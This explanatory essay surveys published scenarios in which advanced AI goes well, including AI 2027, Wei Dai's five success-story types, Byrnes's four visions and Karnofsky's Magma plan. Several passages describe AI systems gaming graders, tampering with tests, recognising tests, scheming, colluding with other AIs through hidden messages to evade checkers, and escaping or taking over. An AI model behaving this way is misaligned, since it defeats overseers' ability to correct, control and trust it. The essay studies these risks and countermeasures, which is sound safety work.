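# Published scenarios in which advanced AI goes well without exceptional coordination

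## What a success story about AI is, and how to test one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers who study the arrival of such systems think it leads to catastrophe by default, and several have described in detail how. A success story is a written account of how people could develop advanced AI without catastrophe.

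Some success stories depend on the great powers agreeing to stop or slow down. Others describe muddling through, which means reaching a good outcome through partial fixes and late reactions, without a plan agreed in advance. These are harder to judge because they depend so much on luck and improvisation, and a reader needs some way to tell plausible luck from wishful thinking.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe by default

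Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that does not is misaligned. The worry that misalignment is the normal result, rather than a rare fault, comes from how developers build these systems. They train a large neural network by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scored well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superintelligence, that a company can write down the principles it wants the system to hold but cannot check whether the training instilled them.

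Graders can verify that a program runs, but outside a fairly narrow range they cannot tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest, so training rewards both equally. The system ends up with whatever dispositions earned the best scores. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the result to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as he must.

A misaligned AI may also scheme, that is, deliberately hide its goals from the people overseeing it. More testing does not obviously help against a schemer, since a system that can recognise a test can behave well for the length of it. Corrigibility would help: it is an AI's willingness to let people correct, alter or shut it down. But an AI with almost any goal has a better chance of reaching it if nobody interferes, so developers cannot expect corrigibility to come free with intelligence. (Talk of an AI's goals and intentions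 is shorthand. Kokotajlo and colleagues invite sceptics to read "behaves as if it understands" wherever they wrote "understands".)

Competition makes this worse. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes, 2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a world in which developers do some safety testing because they couldn't sell anything without it, but hardly anybody has prepared for AI with dangerous goals of its own. If a company in that world finds an ambiguous warning sign, it has to choose between continuing and losing its lead to a rival that may be no more careful.

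How far reality will follow this argument is disputed. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is no consensus in the literature on what goals early systems of this kind would have. They cite an OpenAI training run in which models gamed the grading system to get higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. This supports the point about blind scoring, but it is weak evidence for scheming, since a competent schemer would be very unlikely to reveal its plan.

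### Success without exceptional coordination

Exceptional coordination means a binding, verified agreement among rival states, or among all leading developers, to halt or slow AI development. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, defines such an agreement as a binding framework that covers at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, and restricts models above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability. Convergence Analysis, a research group, judges that an indefinite moratorium would take an unprecedented level of global coordination, which, if correct, is a reason to ask how AI could go well without one.

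It is not always clear whether a story relies on exceptional coordination. In *AI 2027*, American officials draw up a contingency plan to take the data centres of trailing US companies and give them to the leading one, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Other stories have governments force companies to merge. This is heavy-handed coordination, but a state imposes it on its own firms and doesn't need a rival's consent. Treaties are harder to classify because rivals must agree to them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that both of its endings include a late deal between the United States and China.

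It makes sense to sort scenarios that include a treaty by what the treaty is for. If it gives researchers time to make the AI safe, the story depends on exceptional coordination. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the treaty instead settles relations between two powers after one of them already has an aligned AI, so the story got past the main danger without it.

Authors also differ on how much has to go well for a story to count as a success. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* defines an AI as aligned if it behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which could be a dictator. *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) sketches six good outcomes. A reader raised this problem in response, objecting that the first aligned system might be built by bad actors, or by well-meaning people who have no idea what to do with it. The authors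 agreed and said they had left such problems out to keep the piece short.

Success stories also differ in how long success has to last. Convergence Analysis wants an end state with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and does not think that nuclear deterrence has achieved this for nuclear weapons. In the discussion of *What success looks like*, one commenter described the realistic good outcome as the nuclear situation "on steroids", in which several actors hold the technology, most of them respect some norms, and a small disturbance could still wreck everything. Stories of muddling through nearly always describe success by something like this lower standard. A reader can fairly ask what happens after such a story ends, but it would be unfair to fault the story for missing the higher standard.

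### Forecast, nearcast, recommendation, exercise in hope

Four kinds of text describe AI going well (or badly) in narrative form, and readers mix them up constantly.

A forecast is the author's best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast, writing "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and adding that they are not recommending anything. The proper criticism of a forecast is that events have proved it wrong.

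In a nearcast, the author assumes that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's, and works out what would follow and what people ought to do. The word is modeled on "nowcast", an estimate of who would win an election held today. AI arriving soon is easier to picture than AI arriving several decades from now, and it would leave the least time for thinking. The author doesn't have to think the assumption is likely, so objecting that AI will take longer misses the purpose of the exercise.

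A recommendation describes what people should do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so it is not a scenario of muddling through. The recommendation would fail if governments could not do this, but not merely because they probably will not. A recommendation also cannot rely on luck, and Convergence Analysis rules out "getting lucky" as a strategy because it gives nobody anything to do.

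In an exercise in hope, the author supposes that things went well and works backwards to what the world must have been like. Lifland described a similar approach when he told Filan that *AI 2027* has two endings because the team wanted to see what success looks like "if we condition on success". The scenario can depend on luck, provided the author acknowledges it.

*AI 2027* belongs to two of these kinds at once. Its authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, as the forecast, and added the hopeful branch afterwards. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the hopeful branch contains "wildly optimistic miracles". That would be a serious criticism of a forecast, but it is closer to a description of an exercise in hope. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier in several places in that ending than it should, so the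 question still worth arguing about is how big the miracles are.

### Why people write them

The main practical reason to write success stories is to find out what reduces the risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to identify factors that make a good outcome more likely, and for each of their six sketches they listed "catalysts" such as audits, treaties or whistleblower protection. A measure that helps in several stories is a better bet than one that helps in a single story, at least for someone who does not know which story will happen.

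Failed attempts to write a success story are also informative. Lifland told Filan that the *AI 2027* team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. This is limited evidence, because it rests on a handful of people's judgement about what governments would do.

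The other reason is to give critics specific claims to dispute, which vague optimism lacks. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that very few people had tried to set out a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and asked for more attempts, especially from people who disagree with them. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote their drafts, hoped for something detailed enough that readers would call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quoted that remark, called the scenario "way off" and made rival predictions.

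### Listing the assumptions

Testing a story begins with writing down everything that has to be true for it to end well. A generic tale of muddling through might need these six things:

1. Training methods of roughly the present kind can produce an aligned AI.
2. Warning signs appear while people can still contain the system.
3. Someone in the company reports the signs, and the leadership acts on them.
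4. The nearest rival is far enough behind to allow some months of delay.
5. The repair that researchers attempt in those months works.
6. The people who end up in control of the aligned AI use it decently.

The next question is whether each item is a fact about the world or a choice somebody makes. Items 1, 2 and 5 are mostly facts. People can investigate whether alignment is easy and prepare in case it is hard, but they can't decide which it is. Items 3 and 6 are choices. Item 4 is mixed, since the size of a lead depends on earlier decisions about security and investment but is a fact by the time anyone needs the lead.

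In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky observed that his two earlier success stories relied on a leading AI laboratory and a standards body making many good choices. He then argued for a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the community working on the problem hardly grows. Because this later argument relies less on people making good choices, it depends more on the facts being favorable.

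One way to test the facts a scenario assumes is to change them and check whether the story still ends well. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, or if timelines were longer and China had time to build its own chip industry. The choices actors make need a different test. For these, the same essay proposes asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story gives up its lead for no stated reason, the author has probably made an unstated optimistic assumption.

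One commenter on the essay argued that governments often act from ego or whim, so the equilibrium test does not work. The objection has some merit. A leader who ignores incentives might stop a dangerous project or might wreck a careful one. The essay already allows for actors who do not always serve their own interests, as long as the story explains why.

Writing the list also exposes assumptions the author never noticed. While drafting *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project had the United States and China agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it.

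### How the assumptions combine

Suppose a reader gives each of the six items an 80 per cent chance, and suppose the items are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 per cent. Six separate verdicts of "probably" have turned into "probably not".

Independence is rarely a good assumption, though. If AI systems turn out to be easy to steer, then item 1 holds, the repair in item 5 is more likely to work, and warnings may well come in a form that people can read. Say there are three chances in four that the world is forgiving in this general way, in which case each item has a probability of 95 per cent, and one chance in four that it is harsh, in which case each has 35 per cent. Taken alone, every item still comes out at 80 per cent (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80). But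 the chance of all six is now

0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55.

The probability that all six items hold has more than doubled because the successes tend to occur together. A reader who learns that the first item holds should raise the probability of the second from 80 to about 88 per cent, and one who learns that the first five hold should put the sixth at close to 95. If a single underlying fact settled all six, the probability that they all hold would be 80 per cent.

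One assumption can also make another less likely. For example, a long lead over rivals might make a company's leaders complacent about warnings. Some assumptions can't hold together at all. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent. In one discarded case, a single developer was a clear year ahead of everyone while the United States led China by less than a year and no multilateral agreement existed. If six assumptions each have an 80 per cent probability, the probability that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, so the separate estimates do little to narrow it down.

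It is safer to estimate the probability of each item assuming that all the earlier ones have gone well, and then multiply the estimates. This is correct whether or not the items are independent. It also prevents an optimist from counting correlation twice. If the 80 per cent estimates were made this way, the answer is 26 per cent, and correlation between the items is no reason to raise it.

### One exact story and its general type

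Any story detailed enough to be interesting is very unlikely to come true as written. Lifland told Filan that the specific goals the team gave their fictional AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, and that any other specific guess would have been unlikely too. An author can't solve this by choosing the most likely event at every turn, because the resulting story would be too tame. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. In each month it most likely won't happen, but if the months are independent, the chance of getting through three years without it is only about one in three.

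Detail also misleads readers in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely because they are easy to imagine. Scenario writers are as prone to it as anyone. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) adds anchoring, in which every later estimate is based on the first, and finds it more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

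The probability that matters is usually that of a type of story, such as all the stories in which developers notice misalignment late and repair it in time. If ten distinct routes lead to that result and each has a 3 per cent chance, the type has a 30 per cent chance. Disproving one detail, such as the month of a leak or the name of the company, barely changes that probability. GO-Science, the British government's science office, makes the same point in *AI Scenarios 2030*, where it expects the real future to include elements from each of its five scenarios.

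This addition should count the ten routes separately only if one can fail without the others failing. If all ten need alignment to be solvable within a few months, this type of story can be no more probable than that assumption, however many versions people write.

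## Wei Dai's five kinds of success story

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early design for digital money, made the first clear attempt to classify success stories, in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate their work. Dai had noticed that researchers who said they wanted "safe" AI often meant different things, and he thought that asking each for a success story would show what their research was for. He took the term "success story" from Rohin Shah, another safety researcher.

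### The five types

A Sovereign Singleton is an autonomous superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. Its builders might specify those values indirectly, for instance by telling the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Dai recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once hoped to build one. "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a video posted online in 2011.

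A Pivotal Tool does one big thing and then waits for instructions. Its owners use it for a pivotal act, one that drastically changes humanity's chances. They might have it disable the computing hardware of every rival AI project. It might instead scan the brains of safety researchers and run the copies at high speed, so that the copies finish the alignment research before anyone builds a hostile superintelligence.

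A Corrigible Contender has no long-term aims of its own and acts on the short-term wishes of some person or group. It has to compete for resources and influence with equally capable AIs that serve other people, and perhaps with misaligned ones. For example, if every large company and government had such a system, a misaligned AI that escaped from its developer would face thousands of capable opponents.

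In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the world's powers agree to limit AI while researchers work out how to build a very capable system safely. Meanwhile, developers release weaker, fairly safe AIs and use them to cure diseases or solve pressing technical problems. Presumably people would accept a long wait more readily if they were already benefiting from these weaker AIs.

In the Research Assistant story, a project slightly ahead of its competitors builds AI to get further ahead. The AI might do safety or capability research, or it might just make money, which the project spends on computing power and more human researchers.

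The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and the Research Assistant are both unfinished stories. In the first, the agreement is what stops people from building a misaligned superintelligence, not benefits such as a cure for cancer, and the danger returns if the agreement lapses before researchers solve alignment. A Research Assistant gives its owners a lead, but they still have to decide how to use it, and Dai expected them to move on to one of the more definitive stories. (Later authors wrote scenarios in which AI systems doing alignment research are the turning point.) An estimate of the chance that either story ends well therefore has to multiply the chance that it succeeds by the chance that the story that follows does.

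### What each story demands

Dai compared the five types on seven points. The ratings are his rough judgements, and he invited readers to disagree. In the table, "alignment tax" means the speed, money or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer.

| | AI's autonomy | Difficulty of the safety work | Reliance on humans being safe | Lead needed over rivals | Can it afford an alignment tax? | Needs strong global coordination? | Few people have access? |
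|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | Large | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | Large | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Small | Somewhat | No | Yes |

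The column on humans being safe reflects Dai's worry that people, much like AI systems, can fail when put in situations they were never prepared for. An obedient AI could give its users so much power so quickly that they can no longer get sensible answers from their moral ideas. It could invent entertainments far more addictive than social media. Even while sincerely trying to help, it could produce a wrong moral argument that hardly anybody can resist.

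This is why the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool have opposite ratings. A sovereign's builders face the hardest technical problem on the list because they are handing over control permanently, but their weaknesses matter much less once it is running. A tool is easier to make safe, but somebody has to keep giving it orders, and the temptation to misuse it remains for as long as it exists. The Corrigible Contender does badly on both counts, because it must be safe without being any weaker than its rivals and it depends on the good sense of everyone who has one.

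The alignment tax a project can bear also depends on its lead. A project that is far ahead can accept a slower or weaker AI for the sake of safety. Contenders have no lead, so a developer who accepts the tax loses ground to one who doesn't. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver has no lead either, and it can bear the tax only because the agreement holds everyone else back.

### Objections and second thoughts

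David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed some of the ratings. He thought the Pivotal Tool relied very little on humans being safe, since he pictured competent and careful people using it once to gain the power to shut down dangerous AI projects. Another commenter replied that Krueger was describing how likely the humans were to fail, whereas the table rates how much depends on them. That seems right, since a plan can depend heavily on people who are unlikely to fail. Another suggestion was to lower the Corrigible Contender's reliance on humans to "medium", on the grounds that such an AI would follow what its users would want on reflection, but the table still has "high".

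Donald Hobson, another reader, doubted that the classification mattered much for choosing research. He argued that because the field was so young, most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. The reply was that this is only partly true, because some research is motivated by a particular story. For example, work on safe question-answering systems makes most sense for someone who hopes to use a Pivotal Tool.

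Shah questioned the link between the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and global coordination. Dai had credited him with the idea, but in Shah's version people stay in charge and speed up progress with AIs that follow human norms, leaving the harder alignment problem for later. Dai asked whether Shah also had strong coordination in mind. Shah said the world might not need much coordination if the norm-following AIs were as competitive as other AIs, but it would if powerful misaligned AI were really easy to build.

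Two other complaints are about what the list leaves out. One reader wanted a category for partial successes, in which some people survive, along with a good part of what they value. *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories* (2022) makes the broader criticism that Dai describes the form the AI ends up taking but says little about how the world gets there. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to list a story's assumptions. In "Pivotal Tool", for example, Dai does not say who built the tool, how they got so far ahead, or why no government took it from them.

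Dai has doubts about the two stories that need a large lead. When a commenter argued that shutting down all rival projects would make the world much safer, he replied that the owners would then hold an extremely powerful, obedient AI that every government wanted, in a world they had just destabilised. In the 2025 discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he said that if an AI destroyed all the world's specialised chips, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes spreading the work across many institutions and states instead, partly because a laboratory planning to change the world by itself will keep alarming others.

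His case against the sovereign is that MIRI's plan was bad even if alignment is easy. A small team could not find every hidden flaw in its own design, so it could never be confident enough to switch the AI on. If the team was sensible it would not press the button, which made the plan pointless, and if it pressed the button anyway it was reckless. He compares this with cryptography, where experts have published security proofs, had them checked in public and still found years later that some assumption was wrong. He also objects that the plan relied on disputed moral philosophy, gave a few people enormous power without the public's consent, and encouraged companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. (One commenter with long experience of MIRI's staff doubted that the institute had ever planned to take over the world itself.)

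Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He accepted most of these flaws but thought they would afflict any project that built superintelligence, including a large international one. He was less persuaded that MIRI's plan itself, rather than its publicity about AI, had sped up the race. The plan was always meant to be terrible but better than the alternatives, so a list of its faults doesn't refute it. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can stop superintelligence for long. Dai wants to pause or slow down, while Byrnes expects somebody will build it eventually whatever people do.

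### Byrnes's four visions

Byrnes had already published a classification of his own, *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024). He calls the visions caricatures.

In the first vision, helper AIs do what particular people want. Byrnes thinks most people at the companies building language models support this vision. Its supporters tend to expect gradual progress and only a few developers with enough computing power to compete. Some see helpers as a permanent arrangement, but more see them as a temporary one that future people will use to solve the remaining problems.

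In the second vision, autonomous AIs do whatever they think best. Byrnes expects that biological humans would lose control of the future within years of such AIs arriving, so the outcome would depend entirely on the AIs having good values. He doesn't much like this vision, but he thinks it is probably coming and wants people to prepare for it now. In his own research he looks for the innate drives behind human friendship and compassion, so that developers can build something similar into AI.

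The third possibility is enhancing human brains, for example through embryo selection or implants that connect brains to computers. Cleverer people might solve alignment, although they might arrive too late or be only slightly cleverer. Byrnes is more sceptical that enhanced people could become the superintelligences themselves, because neurons are slow and somebody would still have to stop everyone else from building faster AIs.

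The last vision is to refrain from building transformative AI, either for now or forever. Byrnes welcomes delay but points out that people need another plan for the extra time. He considers a permanent ban hopeless because he suspects that human-level AI could run on one consumer graphics card if somebody found the right algorithm. Enforcing the ban would eventually mean suppressing research on algorithms or searching people's homes.

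Byrnes admits that the boundary between helpers and autonomous AIs is the weakest part of the scheme. People who let their AIs act without checking what they do get results faster, so competition could push supervision towards zero. He also accuses optimists of changing their picture of a helper to suit the question. They say that humans will supervise it closely when asked about safety, but that it will think at superhuman speed when asked about competition.

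One commenter replied that useful AI helpers might have to work for the equivalent of months without human contact. If research is to go 30 times faster, humans working at their old speed can do at most 1/30 of it, or about 3 per cent, even if the AIs do their part instantly. The AIs must do the other 97 per cent or so. The commenter thought such systems could still count as helpers if people can monitor them, retrain them and turn off the servers.

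Byrnes answered that he cared more about where the AI's goals come from. An AI that rents a laboratory, orders parts and invents a better solar cell is close to a helper, because its owners know what they want from it. If religious fundamentalists build an AI that only talks to them, but it notices an error in their beliefs and talks them out of their faith, it is much closer to an autonomous AI.

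Byrnes separates stories by whose judgement steers the future, and he groups together stories that differ in how much competition they can withstand. His helper vision covers the Corrigible Contender, the Research Assistant and the AIs of the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. Dai separates these because they depend on different outside conditions. The Pivotal Tool falls into two of Byrnes's categories because the AI is a helper, but he puts the plan to use it to halt everyone else's research in the category of not building transformative AI.

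Dai's Interim Quality-of-Life Improver combines an agreement to hold back with a kind of AI to use in the meantime. Byrnes treats these separately, and a country could have either without the other. Dai also has no category for enhanced brains, even though he had long argued for producing more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection while trying to delay AI. Byrnes thinks more geniuses would speed up dangerous research along with safety research.

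### Which stories can do without a treaty

Dai rates only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver as needing exceptional coordination. The other four types need something else instead. In Shah's version, whether the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs exceptional coordination depends on whether safe AIs can keep up with unsafe ones.

The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool rely on dominance, with one project so far ahead that it needs nobody else's consent. The sovereign's makers must then get its values right before they lose the ability to change them. The tool's owners must find a task that keeps rivals from catching up, and must remain trustworthy afterwards. Both stories require a small group to carry out an enormous plan almost perfectly, so neither is muddling through in the usual sense.

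A Corrigible Contender needs the alignment tax to be close to zero and a great many users to behave tolerably well without a treaty to make them. It also needs defence to be feasible, so that many obedient AIs can contain a few ruthless ones. Byrnes is strongly pessimistic about this, which is probably his main reason for rejecting the helper vision.

The Research Assistant story requires the least at the start, only a small lead and AIs safe enough to do research. But the lead has to last until that research is good enough to make another of the stories possible, and if that story is the Sovereign Singleton or the Pivotal Tool, the lead also has to become very large.

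## Karnofsky's Magma scenario: aligning advanced AI at short notice

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, worked through how a company should use a small lead, a question Dai did not answer. His fictional company, Magma, has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to take precautions before a rival is likely to deploy anything comparable.

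Ajeya Cotra had invented Magma a month earlier in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her scenario, the company trains a model by what she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The model attempts many kinds of difficult work, from programming to forecasting, and people and automatic measures score the results. Cotra assumed that companies race ahead, that this method keeps working as models grow, and that Magma takes only the obvious precautions against a takeover.

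Under those assumptions, she thought a takeover was more likely than not. Because its graders make mistakes, the model scores best by looking safe and deceiving them whenever that earns it more reward. Once many copies of it are doing research in the outside world and people have lost track of what they are doing, seizing control gets the model more reward than obeying does. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it, the model would mostly learn to wait for a better chance.

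Karnofsky keeps the training method but assumes that the company is careful and that the rest of the world is fairly close to that of 2022. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it has not yet fully automated research or made growth explosive, and people still understand very little of what goes on inside a model. These assumptions imply a very sudden jump from an ordinary world to a transformed one. Karnofsky thinks reality will probably be more gradual, but he chose the sudden version because one company making one enormous decision is easier to think about than a long series of small releases.

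### Magma's predicament and its aims

If Magma deploys its AI, the system may be misaligned and take over, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma decides never to build such a dangerous system, a less careful company may build one instead, which he calls inaction risk. Magma therefore has to keep its own systems safe while making it less likely that someone else's AI causes a catastrophe.

The most direct way safe AI could help with this is through defence. Magma's systems could find and repair the security holes that a hostile AI would use, and they could compete with it for money and influence. This works only if the safe systems, with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. Since the unsafe ones keep improving, Magma would have to repeat the effort with each new generation.

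Magma could also use its AI for alignment research and share the results with competitors, which would reduce both risks. The AI could help governments and companies coordinate, for example by designing inspections that detect dangerous projects without exposing trade secrets. Karnofsky adds that it might help a government enforce rules by military means, though he says this use raises many concerns. Finally, it could give advice, such as a better plan for slowing the race than any human has thought of.

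Karnofsky assumes that Magma has a lead over other AI developers, which gives it time to work on alignment without a treaty at the start. In most scenarios of muddling through, developers can only hope for that time.

Ideally the AI would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing, but nobody knows how to score that. Karnofsky suggests also training for three more modest properties: honesty, which he defines as giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions; corrigibility; and legibility, meaning that the AI helps people follow its reasoning. If asked for a better solar panel, a legible system would explain the engineering well enough for a human team to build the panel themselves, whereas an illegible one would hand over factory instructions that work for reasons nobody understands. But training for any of these properties may produce only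 the appearance of it.

### A program with a hidden fault

One example is an AI that writes software from an ordinary-language description of the program someone wants. A supervisor, which may be a mixture of people and automatic tests, reads the code, runs it, asks the AI what the program will do, and then scores the result.

Suppose the program does its job but also tampers with the development environment to make the test results look better than they should. The supervisor misses this and gives a high score. Training then strengthens whatever produced the program, including any tendency to look for tricks that supervisors overlook. This makes further hidden faults more likely, and they will probably be harder to find.

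Magma's first task is to score accurately. It can break the program into pieces small enough for someone to check properly. It can have one AI argue that the code is safe and another argue that it isn't, or find ways to teach the supervisors what the AI knows. It might examine the AI's internal state while it answers questions about the code. It can also spend far longer on each judgement, which is practical if the AI learns from a small number of scores. Where supervisors will still miss some faults, Karnofsky suggests especially heavy penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect.

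Even with perfect scoring, training could not test how an AI would act given a real opportunity to take over, because it never has one in training. Karnofsky has called this the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him and learns what they are like only after they have it.

### Unfamiliar situations, exploits and tests

To prepare for situations that training does not normally contain, Magma can use adversarial training. Researchers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and then penalise the behaviour. They can do this repeatedly. If each round finds and removes the worst 1 per cent of what the previous round left, five rounds reach cases that make up

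0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

of the original total, or one in ten billion. Karnofsky warns that the risk of catastrophe might still be much higher than this, since deployment could offer the AI opportunities that none of the rounds included.

A clever enough system might also work out that every earlier temptation was a test and that the current one is real. Karnofsky would worry much less if researchers could describe a situation to the model's internals without constructing it. His example is finding out how a language model would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody had such a proof in 2022. Magma might use the same technique to simulate a real chance to escape.

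Meanwhile the company should make it hard for its AI to escape. It can keep systems in training off the internet, use its AI to find holes in its own security and watch for employees whom an AI could blackmail or win over. It should also limit the AI's autonomy, for example by having it write a guide to making a new technology instead of doing the whole job itself, so that people can check the plan. These measures limit the damage from a misaligned system, and they may also improve the training, because the AI isn't rewarded for tricks that fail.

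Magma also has to check whether its methods are working. To audit the code-writing AI, it might spend a hundred times the usual effort examining a program that has already passed, or go back to early training with better tools. If the audit finds the hidden fault, Karnofsky wants Magma to conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn other companies, rather than penalise the AI and carry on.

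In one of Karnofsky's tests, Magma puts an AI in a virtual world where it is supposed to help weaker systems but could seize control instead, which it might really want to do. The company promises to spend $10 million running that world and then shut everything down, whatever the AI does. A misaligned AI then has a reason to take over now, since behaving well gains it nothing except the hope that some future AI will reward it. Lifland did not accept this argument for very advanced systems. He thought Karnofsky had relied on an analogy with what humans would do, and needed to show by an expected-value calculation that taking over would be rational.

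Reading an AI's internal state could help with nearly every step, though researchers could do very little of this in 2022. Karnofsky warns that if Magma rewards the AI for internal states that look honest, it may teach the AI to disguise them. A bad result is much more informative if Magma uses the tool only for testing, because the AI hasn't been trained to fool it.

The company could also build deliberately limited systems. Some might lack information about their own situation, or pursue only immediate results. Others might be rewarded when people approve a plan, regardless of how it turns out, so that they gain nothing by tampering with the outcome. Karnofsky doubts that limited systems would be enough alone, but they could help monitor stronger ones.

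### AI systems that check each other

Karnofsky's plan centres on AI systems checking each other. A plain-language version, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, compares Magma to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates directly, but might get them to criticise each other and then only have to check some basic facts.

In the programming example, a second AI reads the code and points out that it tampers with the tests. Karnofsky thinks such a checker could do better than a human, even if it is no cleverer, because it shares whatever unusual abilities allowed the first AI to see the trick. Unlike human supervisors, AI checkers also become more capable along with the systems they check.

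The method can fail when people cannot settle the dispute. The first AI replies that the supposed tampering is a harmless optimisation, both sides produce long and persuasive arguments, and the supervisor can't tell which to believe. Some disputes have an objective test, such as whether an input really did provoke the bad behaviour, but many will not. Karnofsky notes that a company with many disputes it can't resolve has at least learned that misalignment is a serious problem.

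The AIs might also collude. Suppose one proposes a plan that would leave humans powerless, and Magma asks several others to criticise it. A critic able to see the danger may also see that whichever AIs end up in charge could reward it for keeping quiet, while less able critics would notice neither the danger nor the possible reward. The AIs could collude through hidden messages, or without communicating if they all happen to want the same thing.

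Whether an AI would sacrifice its own reward for a future takeover by other AIs depends largely on the kind of goals it acquires. An AI that wants to own many paperclips itself has little reason to do so. One that only wants the world to contain many paperclips might, since it may not mind who makes them.

Karnofsky's main countermeasure is to vary the AI checkers. Magma can use checkers of different sizes, withhold random facts from some, and let only some see the others' internal states. It can also penalize some heavily for false alarms and others for missed faults. Unpredictable differences make it harder for the AIs to coordinate and for each to guess what the others will report.

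Having a variety of checkers also helps when people can't judge the arguments. If a checker rarely raises false alarms, a single warning from it is reason to stop. Less reliable checkers are useful in large numbers, since Magma can be more cautious when more of them object.

Lifland and his co-author added some ideas of their own in a long reply published soon afterwards. Magma could give its critics a fixed total reward and divide it according to how many flaws each one finds. If one critic finds six flaws and another finds four, they receive 60 and 40 per cent, so a critic that stays silent loses its share to the other. But the pair saw no especially promising safeguard for the case where the AIs care about the state of the world and each treats its own choice as evidence of what all the others will choose. Magma would then probably have to make the AIs less capable.

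### What decides the outcome

Karnofsky suspects that people disagree about alignment partly because some think a disaster would require many things to fail, while others think avoiding one would require many things to go right. He thinks neither view is clearly correct, because a single discovery could make him very optimistic or very pessimistic. In the terms used earlier, the parts of his story are strongly correlated.

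Alignment would be easiest if AIs didn't naturally learn to tailor their behaviour to what their graders want to see. Developers could then align them mostly by noticing faults and training them out. Karnofsky thinks this is unlikely, though he knows people who expect it. In the worst case, the AIs would be far more capable than their supervisors. They could recognise every test, disguise their internal states and add new vulnerabilities to the security improvements they suggest, and he expects that none of the measures he lists would then work.

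Karnofsky believed many of the most confident pessimists picture a sudden jump of this kind. Optimists reply that a company could always run a powerful new method with less computing power, get a system only slightly better than the ones it trusts, and continue improving its systems in small steps. Karnofsky found this plausible and did not know the counter-argument.

If neither extreme holds, much depends on whether mutual checking works and how careful companies are. Caution takes time as well as money. AIs may find security bugs quickly, but developing a secure operating system could still take much longer. One careless company could also cause a bad outcome even if the others are careful.

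Even if Magma is careful, many of its methods keep an AI in check only while the AI doubts that it would get away with misbehaving, and each more capable generation might lose that doubt. If every generation had a 5 per cent chance of losing it, the chance of getting through ten generations without this happening would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Karnofsky hopes that AIs will at some point produce successors that are safe without relying on this doubt, but he cannot say when.

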